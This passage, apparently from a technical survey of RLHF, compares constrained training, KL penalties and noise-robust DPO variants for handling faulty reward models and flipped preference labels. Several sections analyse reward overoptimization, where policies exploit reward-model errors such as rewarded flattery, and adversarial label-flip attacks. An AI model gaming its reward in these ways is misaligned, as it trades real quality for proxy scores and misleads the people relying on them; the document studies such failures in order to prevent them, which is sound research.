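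They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of six other automatic measures of wording and diversity stood in for true quality. The method has three steps:

1. Train on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and regularly record both rewards and the true quality.
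2. Fit a surface that predicts quality from the two rewards together, and find its highest point.
3. Train a new policy to stay as close as possible to the reference model while both rewards reach the values at that point, with a learned multiplier for each reward.

The rewards are correlated, so step 2 treats them jointly. The joint proxy points differed from those for each reward alone and worked better as thresholds.

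Moskovitz and colleagues got the best final quality by requiring each reward to hit its proxy point exactly. Requiring it to reach at least that point did slightly worse. An exact target allows negative multipliers, which push a reward back down when it overshoots. Both constraints beat fixed weights, even though the fixed weights were tuned with the same number of preliminary runs. The constrained method was also more stable when training lasted three times as long as planned. A third constraint, which maximised the rewards while keeping them below their proxy points, did worse, and its multipliers swung back and forth.

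The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Lowering them by 10% made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner. Raising them by 10% made training give too little weight to the KL term and push the rewards past the point where they were useful.

This can happen because of how the formula combines the terms. The researchers limited each multiplier to at most 1 to keep training stable, but this doesn't limit how much the rewards count relative to the KL term, whose weight is 2 minus the sum of the two multipliers. If both multipliers reach 0.95, that weight falls to 0.1, and each reward counts 9.5 times as much as staying close to the reference model. The ratio grows without limit as the multipliers approach 1.

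Finding the thresholds required several complete training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a search that adjusts them during a single run. It reached good quality with much less computation. They had to start the search near the reference model's scores and limit the time spent on each pair of thresholds, because it would otherwise set targets the policy couldn't reach. All versions need some access to true quality. The experiments cover only two rewards and a model that was already small in 2023.

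### A fixed price for exceeding the threshold

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to learning the multiplier at all. The standard guarantee for Lagrangian training covers the average of all the policies it passes through, and averaging the parameters of a large model isn't practical. Their method, CS-RLHF, keeps the threshold but fixes the price of exceeding it:

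$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-b\big).$$

They also add the usual KL penalty. This is posterior regularization with penalized slack, so the slack penalty caps the multiplier. With a slack penalty of $\ln 6$, the three models in the table above would end at flag rates of 10%, 40% and 5%. The slack penalty acts like a fixed weight while the model exceeds the bound, and like a threshold once the model meets it.

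During training, the penalty is either fully on or off. If the penalty weight is 2 and meeting the bound requires a multiplier of 1.79, the penalty will be on in about nine of every ten steps once the flag rate settles near the bound. Each switch depends on an estimate of the flag rate, so small samples make the timing noisy.

Pandit and colleagues prove a limit on how far the best policy for the penalised objective can exceed the bound. This policy scores at least as well on that objective as the best policy that meets the bound, so any violation must bring enough extra reward to offset its penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the violation is therefore at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. They state the same limit for rewards that can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, but the extra reward can then be twice as large, so the limit should be $2R_{\max}/\lambda$.

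This result implies that keeping the violation below 1 percentage point, with rewards between 0 and 1, requires a penalty weight of 100. That weight would make the constraint almost strict and remove any useful cap on the annotator's influence. A developer with a reliable annotator may want that, but one with an unreliable annotator needs a low weight and has to accept larger violations. The researchers used a moderate weight, chosen by experiment.

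They also criticise the cost model in Safe RLHF. Five answers to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels. Even if all five answers are safe, the comparisons push up the cost of the least safe one, possibly above zero. Pandit and colleagues also found that the cost model reacted to alarming words. It gave an unsafe rating to an answer that declined to explain lock-picking and suggested calling a locksmith.

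In a test on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, this cost model approved only 94. A new cost model, trained on safety labels alone, approved 786, and human experts confirmed that 714 of those were safe. The older cost model must therefore have rejected at least 628 safe answers. A threshold on its average score would have pushed the policy to avoid many harmless answers.

People compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred CS-RLHF in 677 cases and Safe RLHF in 455. For helpfulness, they preferred CS-RLHF in 602 cases and Safe RLHF in 503. CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the objective, so this comparison doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

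### Getting the last model to converge

In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) accept the same criticism of Lagrangian training but keep the learned multiplier. Developers deploy the last model from a training run, so that model needs to be good.

The instability appears even in a simple problem such as maximising $xy$ over $x$ while minimising it over $y$, where the solution is $x = y = 0$. If both variables take gradient steps of size 0.1, each update multiplies their distance from the solution by about 1.005, so they spiral outwards, doubling the distance in about 140 steps. The policy and the multiplier can oscillate in the same way. The multiplier keeps growing while the flag rate is above its bound, so it is too large by the time the rate reaches the bound. The rate then falls below the bound,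 the multiplier shrinks, and the rate rises again.

Li and colleagues use optimistic updates, which take the recent trend into account. In their experiments, the multiplier's update replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. Suppose the flag rate was 20 percentage points above the bound at the previous step and is now 10 points above. An ordinary update raises the multiplier in proportion to 10, while the optimistic update uses $2\times10-20=0$ and leaves it unchanged, because the violation is falling fast.

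The distance between the latest policy and the solution provably has an upper limit that shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a reference model that gives every answer a nonzero probability, and at least one policy that meets every constraint by a margin. If the policy is a neural network with imperfect updates, it approaches a region around the solution, and the size of that region depends on the update errors.

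To test the method on Alpaca-7B, the researchers deliberately used large steps. Their multiplier step size was 12 to 50 times that in the original Safe RLHF experiments, and their policy learning rate was about five times as high. With these settings, the optimistic version met the safety constraint, while ordinary updates ended with worse safety scores. This shows that optimism makes training more tolerant of bad settings, but ordinary updates may work well enough with small steps. Faster convergence also doesn't correct a cost model's mistakes.

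### Solving for the multiplier separately

The two-way interaction disappears if we use the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ instead of training the policy. As in posterior regularization, a simple search can then find the multiplier that meets the bound.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) applies this to preferences from two groups of people. The goal is to serve a target population as well as possible while keeping the average reward of a protected group above a minimum. Both groups have compared the same pairs of answers, and no new data can be collected. The method fits a reward model to each group's comparisons and then searches for the multiplier on the protected group's reward.

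Errors in the fitted rewards carry over to the constraint. Latham and Moharrami calculate how far the protected group's estimated average could be from the true one, and offer a cautious version of the constraint that allows for the difference. Their guarantee holds however the groups' labels depend on each other, even if the groups share errors. But it requires each group to follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, so it covers random noise in the comparisons but not systematic bias. It also requires exact averages over all possible answers, which are available for a fixed list of candidates but not for free text.

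A similar search can apply a threshold without changing the model's parameters. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use the reference model to sample several answers to each of a small set of calibration prompts. They then find the multiplier $\lambda$ by reweighting those samples, much as Khalifa and colleagues did. When a user sends a prompt, the system samples several answers and returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$.

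With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave $\lambda=0.6$. Smaller values violated the threshold, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. When scored with separate reward and cost models, choosing among several answers in this way gave the best balance of any method that leaves the model frozen, though Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better.

GPT-4o-mini's judgements hardly differed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge confuses helpfulness with harmlessness, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that the specialised models, which came from the Safe RLHF project, may share errors with the cost model that the method used. If so, satisfying the threshold would improve their scores more than it improves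 the answers.

After calibration, the multiplier is a fixed weight, so it won't adjust if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. The average cost can then drift away from the threshold, as it does under reward mixing.

### Advantages of fixed weights

Reward mixing needs no second update rule, no running estimate of the cost and no step size for a multiplier, so there are fewer parts to check if something goes wrong. The objective also stays the same throughout training.

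A fixed weight also avoids the problem of impossible targets. Suppose an annotator flags 10% of answers at random, whatever they contain. No policy can then get its flag rate below 10%. With a threshold of 5%, a learned multiplier would keep growing, and in Safe RLHF the weight on helpfulness would sink towards zero. With a fixed weight, the optimisation problem always has a solution, and in this case the random flags wouldn't change the policy.

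Thresholds can hide trade-offs, too. In the running example, lowering the flag rate to 10% takes a KL divergence of 0.23 nats if the rate starts at 40%, but 1.15 nats if it starts at 80%. A developer who looks only at the final flag rate would see 10% in both cases. With a fixed weight, the developer decides in advance how much reward to give up for each flag avoided. Anyone who uses a threshold should at least record the multiplier, since an unusually high value may mean that the annotator is faulty or the bound is unrealistic.

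A threshold also gives no credit for doing better than required. If the threshold is 10%, a policy with a 10% flag rate counts the same as one with no flags. That makes sense if the remaining flags are mostly the annotator's mistakes. If the annotator is nearly always right and each flagged answer causes real harm, a fixed weight is better because it rewards every flag avoided.

### Is the threshold easier to know than the weight?

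A sceptic can object that training with a threshold requires just as much trust, but in the bound $b$ rather than the weight. If $b$ is wrong, the method will precisely enforce the wrong bound.

The usual reply is that $b$ is easier to know than the weight, which is largely true for a detector that flags answers. A developer can estimate how often the detector flags good answers by running it on 300 answers that careful reviewers have approved. If it flags 30, the estimate is 10% with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The developer can't find the weight of $\ln 6$ with a measurement like this, because the weight depends on the model's initial flag rate, the KL coefficient and every other reward.

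Moderate errors in the threshold also do limited harm in the running example. With a threshold of 5%, 10% or 15%, the share of bad answers after training is 28%, 31% or 34%. The exact threshold matters less than the large number of bad answers the annotator misses.

The reply is much weaker for scores from a model trained on comparisons. Latham and Moharrami point out that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves every comparison unchanged. The comparisons can't determine, then, what an average of −3 means. Reward mixing doesn't have this problem, because such a shift doesn't change which policy is best. Safe RLHF uses safety labels to fix the zero point, but it still set thresholds of 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, and neither number corresponds to a particular rate of harmful answers. Requiring an improvement over the reference model's average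 would cancel out the shift, but that is a different constraint, and it guarantees little if the reference model is poor.

Even a threshold that is right at first can become wrong as the policy changes. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the method of Moskovitz and colleagues on Alpaca-7B, using a larger reward model's score as a proxy for true quality. The constraint kept the smaller reward model's score near the threshold, but the larger model's score kept changing. This may be because the smaller model became less reliable. It picked the better of two answers 76% of the time when the answers resembled its training data, but only 58% of the time when they didn't. These unfamiliar answers became more common as training went on.

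The same can happen with simple flags. If training leads the policy towards a style in which the detector flags only 2% of good answers but still catches 70% of bad ones, a 10% bound that was meant to allow no bad answers would allow 12% of the answers to be bad.

The developer can detect this by having people check a new sample of the policy's answers during training, and can then update $b$. Moskovitz and colleagues' method also depends on such checks of true quality. If the developer can't afford them, the bound is a guess, like the weight. In that case, a modest fixed weight, or a threshold with a small penalty for violating it, at least limits how far a wrong guess can move the model.

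## What a KL penalty does and does not protect against

Preference training usually has some protection against a wrong reward, because it penalises KL divergence from the reference model. The reward determines what changes, and the penalty limits how much. Posterior regularization instead uses KL divergence to select the smallest change that satisfies its constraint.

### A limit on distance, whatever the direction

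In the running example, lowering the flag rate from 40% to 10% takes 0.23 nats. The same 0.23 nats could raise the flag rate from 40% to 73%. They could also raise the probability of a failure that the annotator doesn't check for, such as invented quotations, from 1% to about 13%:

$$0.13\ln\frac{0.13}{0.01}+0.87\ln\frac{0.87}{0.99}\approx 0.22.$$

A developer who monitors only the KL divergence can't tell these three policies apart. Rare failures can grow the most in relative terms. For example, one that starts at 0.1% could reach about 7%.

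The KL penalty applies to every change in the policy, so the policy changes only where the reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty itself never encourages a failure, but it doesn't protect against one that the reward encourages by mistake.

### One β for every annotator

At the optimum of RLHF, a reward gap of $\Delta r$ between two answers shifts their log-odds by $\Delta r/\beta$. A gap of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds by about 148 at $\beta=0.1$ and by 2.7 at $\beta=0.5$. This holds whether the gap reflects a real difference in quality or an error in the reward model.

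Suppose the training reward is the sum of two scores, one from a reliable arithmetic checker and one from a judge that overrates flattering answers. Each score gives 0.2 extra units to the answers it favours. With a KL coefficient of $\beta=0.1$, each score multiplies the odds of those answers by 7.4. Doubling $\beta$ reduces both factors to 2.7, so a developer who raises it to limit the judge's influence also reduces the checker's. To adjust them separately, the developer needs a weight for each score, or a cap on each constraint's Lagrange multiplier, as in posterior regularization with penalized slack.

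In DPO, $\beta$ limits the policy even less directly. The loss for one comparison is $-\ln\sigma(z)$, with the margin

$$z=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer recorded as better and $y_l$ the other. If many annotators had judged the pair and 90% preferred $y_w$, the best margin would be $\ln 9\approx 2.2$. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as $z$ grows, whatever the value of $\beta$, so a flexible model can move as far as training takes it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, note that $\beta$ only scales each example's gradient and can't change its direction.

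One example has three possible answers and a single comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The reference model gives $a$ and $b$ a probability of 45% each, and gives the worst answer, $c$, 10%. The DPO loss is lowest when $b$ has zero probability, however the policy divides the rest between $a$ and $c$. Training could therefore end with $c$ at 50%, although no annotator chose it.

### Overoptimization, once and repeatedly

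To study overoptimization, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they trained a policy to maximise a smaller model's score, the gold score first rose as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, then fell. A KL penalty can stop the policy before that decline, but only if the developer knows roughly where the decline begins, which depends on the reward model.

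Developers often respond to overoptimization by collecting new comparisons on the trained policy's answers, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters and the trained reward models had 70 million. In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy was about 200 nats from the reference model, and the gold score became negative. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained at the end.

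Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the reference model each round worked best. A policy that continued from the previous round did not recover from early overoptimization.

These results are better evidence of what happens at a given distance than of what a strong penalty would prevent. With $\beta=0.0001$, the penalty for a distance of 200 nats was only 0.02 units of reward, even though a policy that far from the reference model could almost always give an answer that the reference model would produce once in $10^{87}$ attempts.

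### Catastrophic Goodhart

A small KL divergence isn't always safe either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are policies with an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like.

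The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of rewards above it to $c/t$. Each of these answers earns more than $t$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)},$$

where $P(U>t)$ is the original probability of exceeding the threshold. The table uses $c=10$ and compares a heavy tail, $P(U>t)=t^{-3}$, with an exponential one, $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$. The average reward rises by 10 to 15 units in every case.

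| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference model 99.99% of the time. If true value has a light tail, the average true value hardly changes, so nearly all the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues named this result after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

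The theorem applies to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text, and it doesn't require the error to be independent of true value. A more reassuring counterpart assumes that error and value are independent, that both have light tails, and that value has no upper limit. Under those assumptions, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true value. In the paper's counterexample, true value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the reward contains errors only for answers with true values between −1 and 1. Extremely high rewards then come almost entirely from these ordinary answers. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value approaches 0 as selection favours ever higher rewards. The limit should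 be 1, but in both cases the average true value stops improving.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger reward model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found nothing that a policy could exploit while keeping KL divergence low. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and add only about 0.02 units of reward.

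This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for these models. But light-tailed rewards don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The theorem also doesn't imply that training would find the bad policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow. They attribute the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed to a dependence between error and quality, which can do harm without any heavy tail.

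A detector that returns only 0 or 1 can't cause the catastrophic version because its average can't exceed 1. A KL divergence of 0.0024 nats can change its flag rate by at most 3.5 percentage points. But limiting a reward's range can introduce other errors if the differences between extreme outcomes matter.

### Staying where the reward model is reliable

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, but the reward model may not be accurate there. The behaviour-supported method of Dai and colleagues instead limits the policy to the region where the reward model is accurate. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in the answers it was trained on. Training assigns the lowest possible value to tokens that those answers don't support. Supported tokens keep their ordinary value, so the policy can move far from the reference model as long as its answers resemble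 the ones the reward model was trained on. Since a language model gives every token some probability, the developer has to choose a cut-off below which a token counts as unsupported.

A KL penalty prevents errors on answers unlike those in the original comparisons, but not on answers similar to them. If annotators often rewarded flattery in those comparisons, flattering answers are common in the data, so the penalty does not prevent that error.

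An ensemble of reward models can catch errors that its members don't share. Training can use their average score or their lowest score, which is more cautious. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds worked no better than using the latest one alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, both the average and the lowest score came close to the results of pooling the comparisons. But if three reward models all overrate flattery by one unit, so does their lowest score. This is a realistic concern because judge models' errors are strongly correlated.

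A pessimistic method assumes a lower reward where the reward is uncertain. Liu and colleagues choose the policy that does best against an adversary, which picks a reward model that fits the comparisons reasonably well but gives the policy a low score. This problem reduces to minimising the DPO loss plus an imitation loss, which favours answers that the data cover well, such as the preferred ones. In the example with three answers, adding the imitation loss moves all the probability to $a$ and none to $c$.

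With pessimistic training that uses an imitation loss, the remaining gap in quality between the trained policy and a target policy provably shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the data cover the target policy's answers and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. This pessimism protects against missing comparisons much better than against biased ones, because if the annotator wrongly prefers an answer $b$, the imitation loss teaches the policy to produce $b$.

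### When the reference model is wrong

A KL penalty also preserves the reference model's mistakes. Suppose the reference model gives a rejected answer 20 times the probability of the preferred one, and the preferred answer's true reward is higher by 1. At $\beta=0.5$, the best policy still makes the rejected answer 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. At $\beta=0.1$, the preferred answer becomes more likely.

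Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the general condition for the policy to favour the preferred answer:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}>-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

They conclude that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if this holds for every pair. If it fails, DPO can lower its loss by making the preferred answer more likely than before, even though the policy still favours the rejected one.

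The warning is useful, but the conclusion seems too strong. As the paper acknowledges, RLHF's best policy also favours the rejected answer when the condition fails. With a flexible policy and enough labels for each pair, the DPO loss is lowest where $\sigma(z)=\sigma(\Delta r)$, which gives the same policy. The condition therefore determines whether this shared policy matches the annotators' preferences. The two methods can still produce different policies in practice, for instance because most pairs have only one label.

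The proposed remedy adds a margin to the DPO loss, which requires the policy to favour the preferred answer by more. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 28.9% to 32.6%. A stricter version requires the policy to favour the answer the annotator preferred in every pair. That makes sense for a reliable annotator, but it gives an unreliable one more influence than ordinary DPO does.

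The quality of the reference model matters in experiments too. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) added poor answers to the data for the reference model and left the preference data unchanged. Policies that started from the better reference model earned clearly more reward than those that started from the worse one, until both were more than 10 nats from where they began.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

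All these methods limit the damage after wrong labels have entered the reward. Several variants of DPO instead account for label errors in the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives two such losses for a known flip rate $\epsilon$, the probability that any given label is reversed.

Write $\ell(z)=-\ln\sigma(z)$ for the ordinary loss. Reversing a pair changes $z$ to $-z$, so the model's probability for the recorded label is $(1-\epsilon)\sigma(z)+\epsilon\,\sigma(-z)$. By Jensen's inequality, minus the log of that probability is at most

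$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(z)=(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z)+\epsilon\,\ell(-z).$$

This is the smoothed loss, known as conservative DPO or cDPO.

To derive the bias-corrected loss, we look for a function $\hat\ell$ whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label. A pair keeps its true label with probability $1-\epsilon$, which gives one equation for each order of the answers:

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\hat\ell(z)+\epsilon\,\hat\ell(-z)=\ell(z),\qquad (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\ell(-z)+\epsilon\,\hat\ell(z)=\ell(-z).$$

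Multiplying the first by $1-\epsilon$ and the second by $\epsilon$, subtracting the second product from the first, and dividing by $1-2\epsilon$ gives the Robust DPO (rDPO) loss described earlier.

If 90% of careful judgements would favour the first answer but annotators flip one label in ten, 82% of the recorded labels will favour it. Ordinary DPO learns 82%, and the corrected loss recovers 90%. The smoothed loss learns only 76%, because it moves the preference further towards 50% when the label errors have already moved it that way.

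The smoothed loss has an advantage when each pair has only one label. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin upwards at $\epsilon=0.1$, before multiplying by $\beta$.

| Margin $z$ | DPO | Smoothed | Bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 2.2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 |

The smoothed loss pushes the margin up to $\ln 9\approx 2.2$ and pulls it back if it goes higher, which caps the influence of a single label, much as a penalty on slack caps a multiplier. The corrected loss has a guarantee about averages over many pairs, but it always pushes with a weight of at least 0.125, so a wrong label can keep pushing a model that is flexible enough to fit each pair separately further in the wrong direction.

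For simple log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues show that the corrected loss needs about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO with clean labels, where $\epsilon$ is the flip rate. This factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

They tested both losses by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews after randomly reversing 40% of the preferences. With the noisy labels, the corrected loss scored 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the smoothed loss 0.83.

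### Judging labels one by one

A single flip rate can't identify which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces it with a probability that varies by example. Other methods use the policy's margin to decide which labels to doubt. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each label as a mixture of correct, reversed and tied. When the policy strongly contradicts a label, the method treats that label as more likely to be reversed and gives the opposite preference more weight in the loss. In that paper's main comparison on ordinary data, the smoothed loss did worse than plain DPO in 18 of 21 tests.

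*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and replaces the label's modelled probability with $w_i\sigma(z_i)+(1-w_i)\sigma(-z_i)$. A label with weight 1 counts fully, one with weight one half has no effect, and one with weight 0 counts as its opposite. A penalty for lowering the weight keeps it at 1 unless the policy clearly favours the response labelled worse.

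Each method was used to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons, some of which had been reversed at random. The table shows the percentage of wins against DPO trained on the original labels, as scored by a separate reward model. The smoothed and corrected losses were given the true flip rate.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
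| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Smoothed (cDPO) | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Bias-corrected (rDPO) | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability weights (RW-DPO) | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The last two methods held up well, but probably not because they found the wrong labels. PLC-DPO corrected reversed pairs no more often than chance would predict. The reliability weights flagged only about 30% of the reversed pairs, along with 11–13% of the others. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers had reversed no pairs, so part of the gain may come from handling errors already in the data, or from a gentler loss.

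There is also a limit to how accurately any method can detect reversed labels. Even if we knew the true reward gap $d$ exactly, and a label was equally likely to be right or reversed, a judgment based on that one label would be wrong with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for a gap of 1.

Systematic labelling errors are harder to correct than random ones. In simulations, the reliability weights reduced estimation error by 40% relative to DPO when the label flips were random, but by only 21% when the flips depended on an irrelevant feature of the answers. A policy that has learned the annotator's bias agrees with the biased labels, so it gives little indication that they are wrong.

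### A flip rate compared with an error bound

A flip rate of 10% is a much stronger statement about an annotator than an error bound of 10%, because it means every label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever its content. In 1,000 comparisons, we would expect 100 errors, give or take about 10, so a flip rate of 10% nearly always implies an error bound of 12%. The reverse doesn't hold, because a bound allows the errors to fall on any of the comparisons.

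Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 comparisons pit a long answer against a short one. The annotator always chooses the long one and is wrong in half of these cases, but makes no other errors. An error bound of 10% is then true, and it allows both the correct labels and the annotator's labels, so other evidence is needed to choose between them. A flip rate of 10% is right on average, but the actual rate is 50% in the 200 long-short comparisons and 0% in the rest. Because the annotator prefers the long answer 100% of the time, more than the 90% that random flips could produce, the corrected loss pushes towards length without limit.

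The two also fail differently when the developer is too pessimistic. Setting the error bound too high reduces the annotator's influence. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 20% when the true rate is 10%, the corrected loss has no finite optimum for any preference recorded more than 80% of the time. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with clean labels, the corrected loss had an estimation error of 0.445, compared with 0.162 for DPO.

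In DPO, the closest counterpart to an error bound is a limit on the number of wrong labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that an attacker has reversed at most $K$ labels, chosen to do the most harm. For log-linear policies, reversing a label changes the gradient by an amount that depends only on how much the two answers differ. The developer can therefore calculate in advance how much harm reversing each label could do, and discard or down-weight the $K$ most dangerous pairs.

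The guarantee holds whichever $K$ labels are wrong, so the errors don't have to be random. But discarding good pairs also distorts training, and the paper's bound, computed from the pairs' potential harm, is never lower than the corresponding bound for plain DPO. Trimming helps only if training on the remaining pairs has much the same effect on the policy as training on the full set, and it helps most when the wrong labels are concentrated among the pairs with the most potential harm.

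The table sets these methods beside the earlier ones.

| Method | What the designer has to know | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior regularization, strict bound | The right average $b$ | The method pushes as hard as necessary to meet the wrong average |
| Posterior regularization, price on slack | $b$, and a limit $\sigma$ on the annotator's influence | The shift in log-odds stays within $\sigma$ if every projection starts from a fixed reference model |
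| Generalized expectation criteria | A target average and a weight | With a squared or KL penalty, the push grows with the distance from the wrong target |
| Learning from measurements | A measured value and its likely error | Assuming too little error overrides better evidence; assuming too much wastes the measurement |
| Error bounds | An upper limit $\eta$ for each annotator | If too high, the annotator loses influence; if too low, the model copies its mistakes |
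| Reward mixing | How much each reward is worth | Training keeps removing flags when only mistaken ones remain |
| KL-penalised RLHF | One $\beta$, and a reference model worth staying near | If $\beta$ is too low, the policy exploits reward errors; if too high, it keeps the reference model's faults |
| Behaviour-supported regularization | Where the reward model is reliable | Errors on familiar answers remain |
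| Reward ensembles | That the reward models make different errors | Shared errors remain |
| Pessimism with an imitation loss | That the recorded preferences are mostly right | The policy imitates wrongly preferred answers |
| Smoothed DPO | A rough flip rate $\epsilon$ | If too high, the policy learns weak preferences; if too low, single labels count too much |
| Bias-corrected DPO | The exact $\epsilon$, and that errors are random | If too high, clear preferences have no finite optimum; if too low, some bias remains |
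| Label-by-label correction | That the policy's disagreement usually signals a wrong label | Training discounts correct labels and keeps biases that the policy has learned |
| Trimming the most dangerous pairs | An upper limit $K$ on wrong labels | If too low, the guarantee no longer applies; if too high, training loses good data |

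## What a constraint on an average cannot guarantee

Suppose a developer knows the annotator's exact error rates, derives the bound from them, and trains a model that meets it. The model may still give many bad answers, as it does in the running example.

### Errors the annotator misses

The annotator in that example flags 70% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. The table shows the expected numbers per 1,000 answers for the reference model, its projection to a 10% flag rate, and a policy with no flagged answers.

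| | Reference model | Flag rate of 10% | No flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, flagged | 350 | 87.5 | 0 |
| Bad, not flagged | 150 | 225 | 250 |
| Good, flagged | 50 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Good, not flagged | 450 | 675 | 750 |
| All bad answers | 500 | 312.5 | 250 |

The projection removes three quarters of the bad answers that the annotator catches, but the ones it misses become more common.

Let $\theta$ be the share of the reference model's answers that are bad, $s$ the share of bad answers that the annotator flags, and $f$ the share of good answers that it flags. Among the unflagged answers, the bad share is

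$$\frac{\theta(1-s)}{\theta(1-s)+(1-\theta)(1-f)}=\frac{0.15}{0.15+0.45}=25\%.$$

The multiplier doesn't appear in this formula. The projection can't bring the share of bad answers below 25%, however strict the bound, and neither can a fixed penalty per flag, because both reweight answers only by whether the annotator flags them. This minimum falls to 10% if the annotator flags 90% of bad answers, and to about 1% if it flags 99%.

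Checking the result with the same annotator would hide the problem. The earlier relation between flags and bad answers assumes fixed error rates, but the projection has changed them. For example, the annotator now flags only 1.8% of the good answers. Using the relation anyway would imply that a model with a 10% flag rate has no bad answers, although many poor models have the same flag rate as a perfect one.

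A second annotator helps if it catches bad answers that the first misses. If it has the same error rates but errs independently, the share of bad answers among those neither annotator flags falls from 25% to 10%. If it is a copy of the first, the share stays at 25%. Judge models fall between these cases, since their errors overlap.

### One failing group behind a good average

An average also doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose 10% of prompts are hard, and the reference model answers 95% of the hard prompts and 45% of the ordinary ones badly. Half of all its answers are still bad, and the overall flag rate remains 40%. The table compares one 10% limit for all prompts with a separate 10% limit for each group.

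| | Ordinary prompts: flagged | Ordinary prompts: bad | Hard prompts: flagged | Hard prompts: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 37% | 45% | 67% | 95% |
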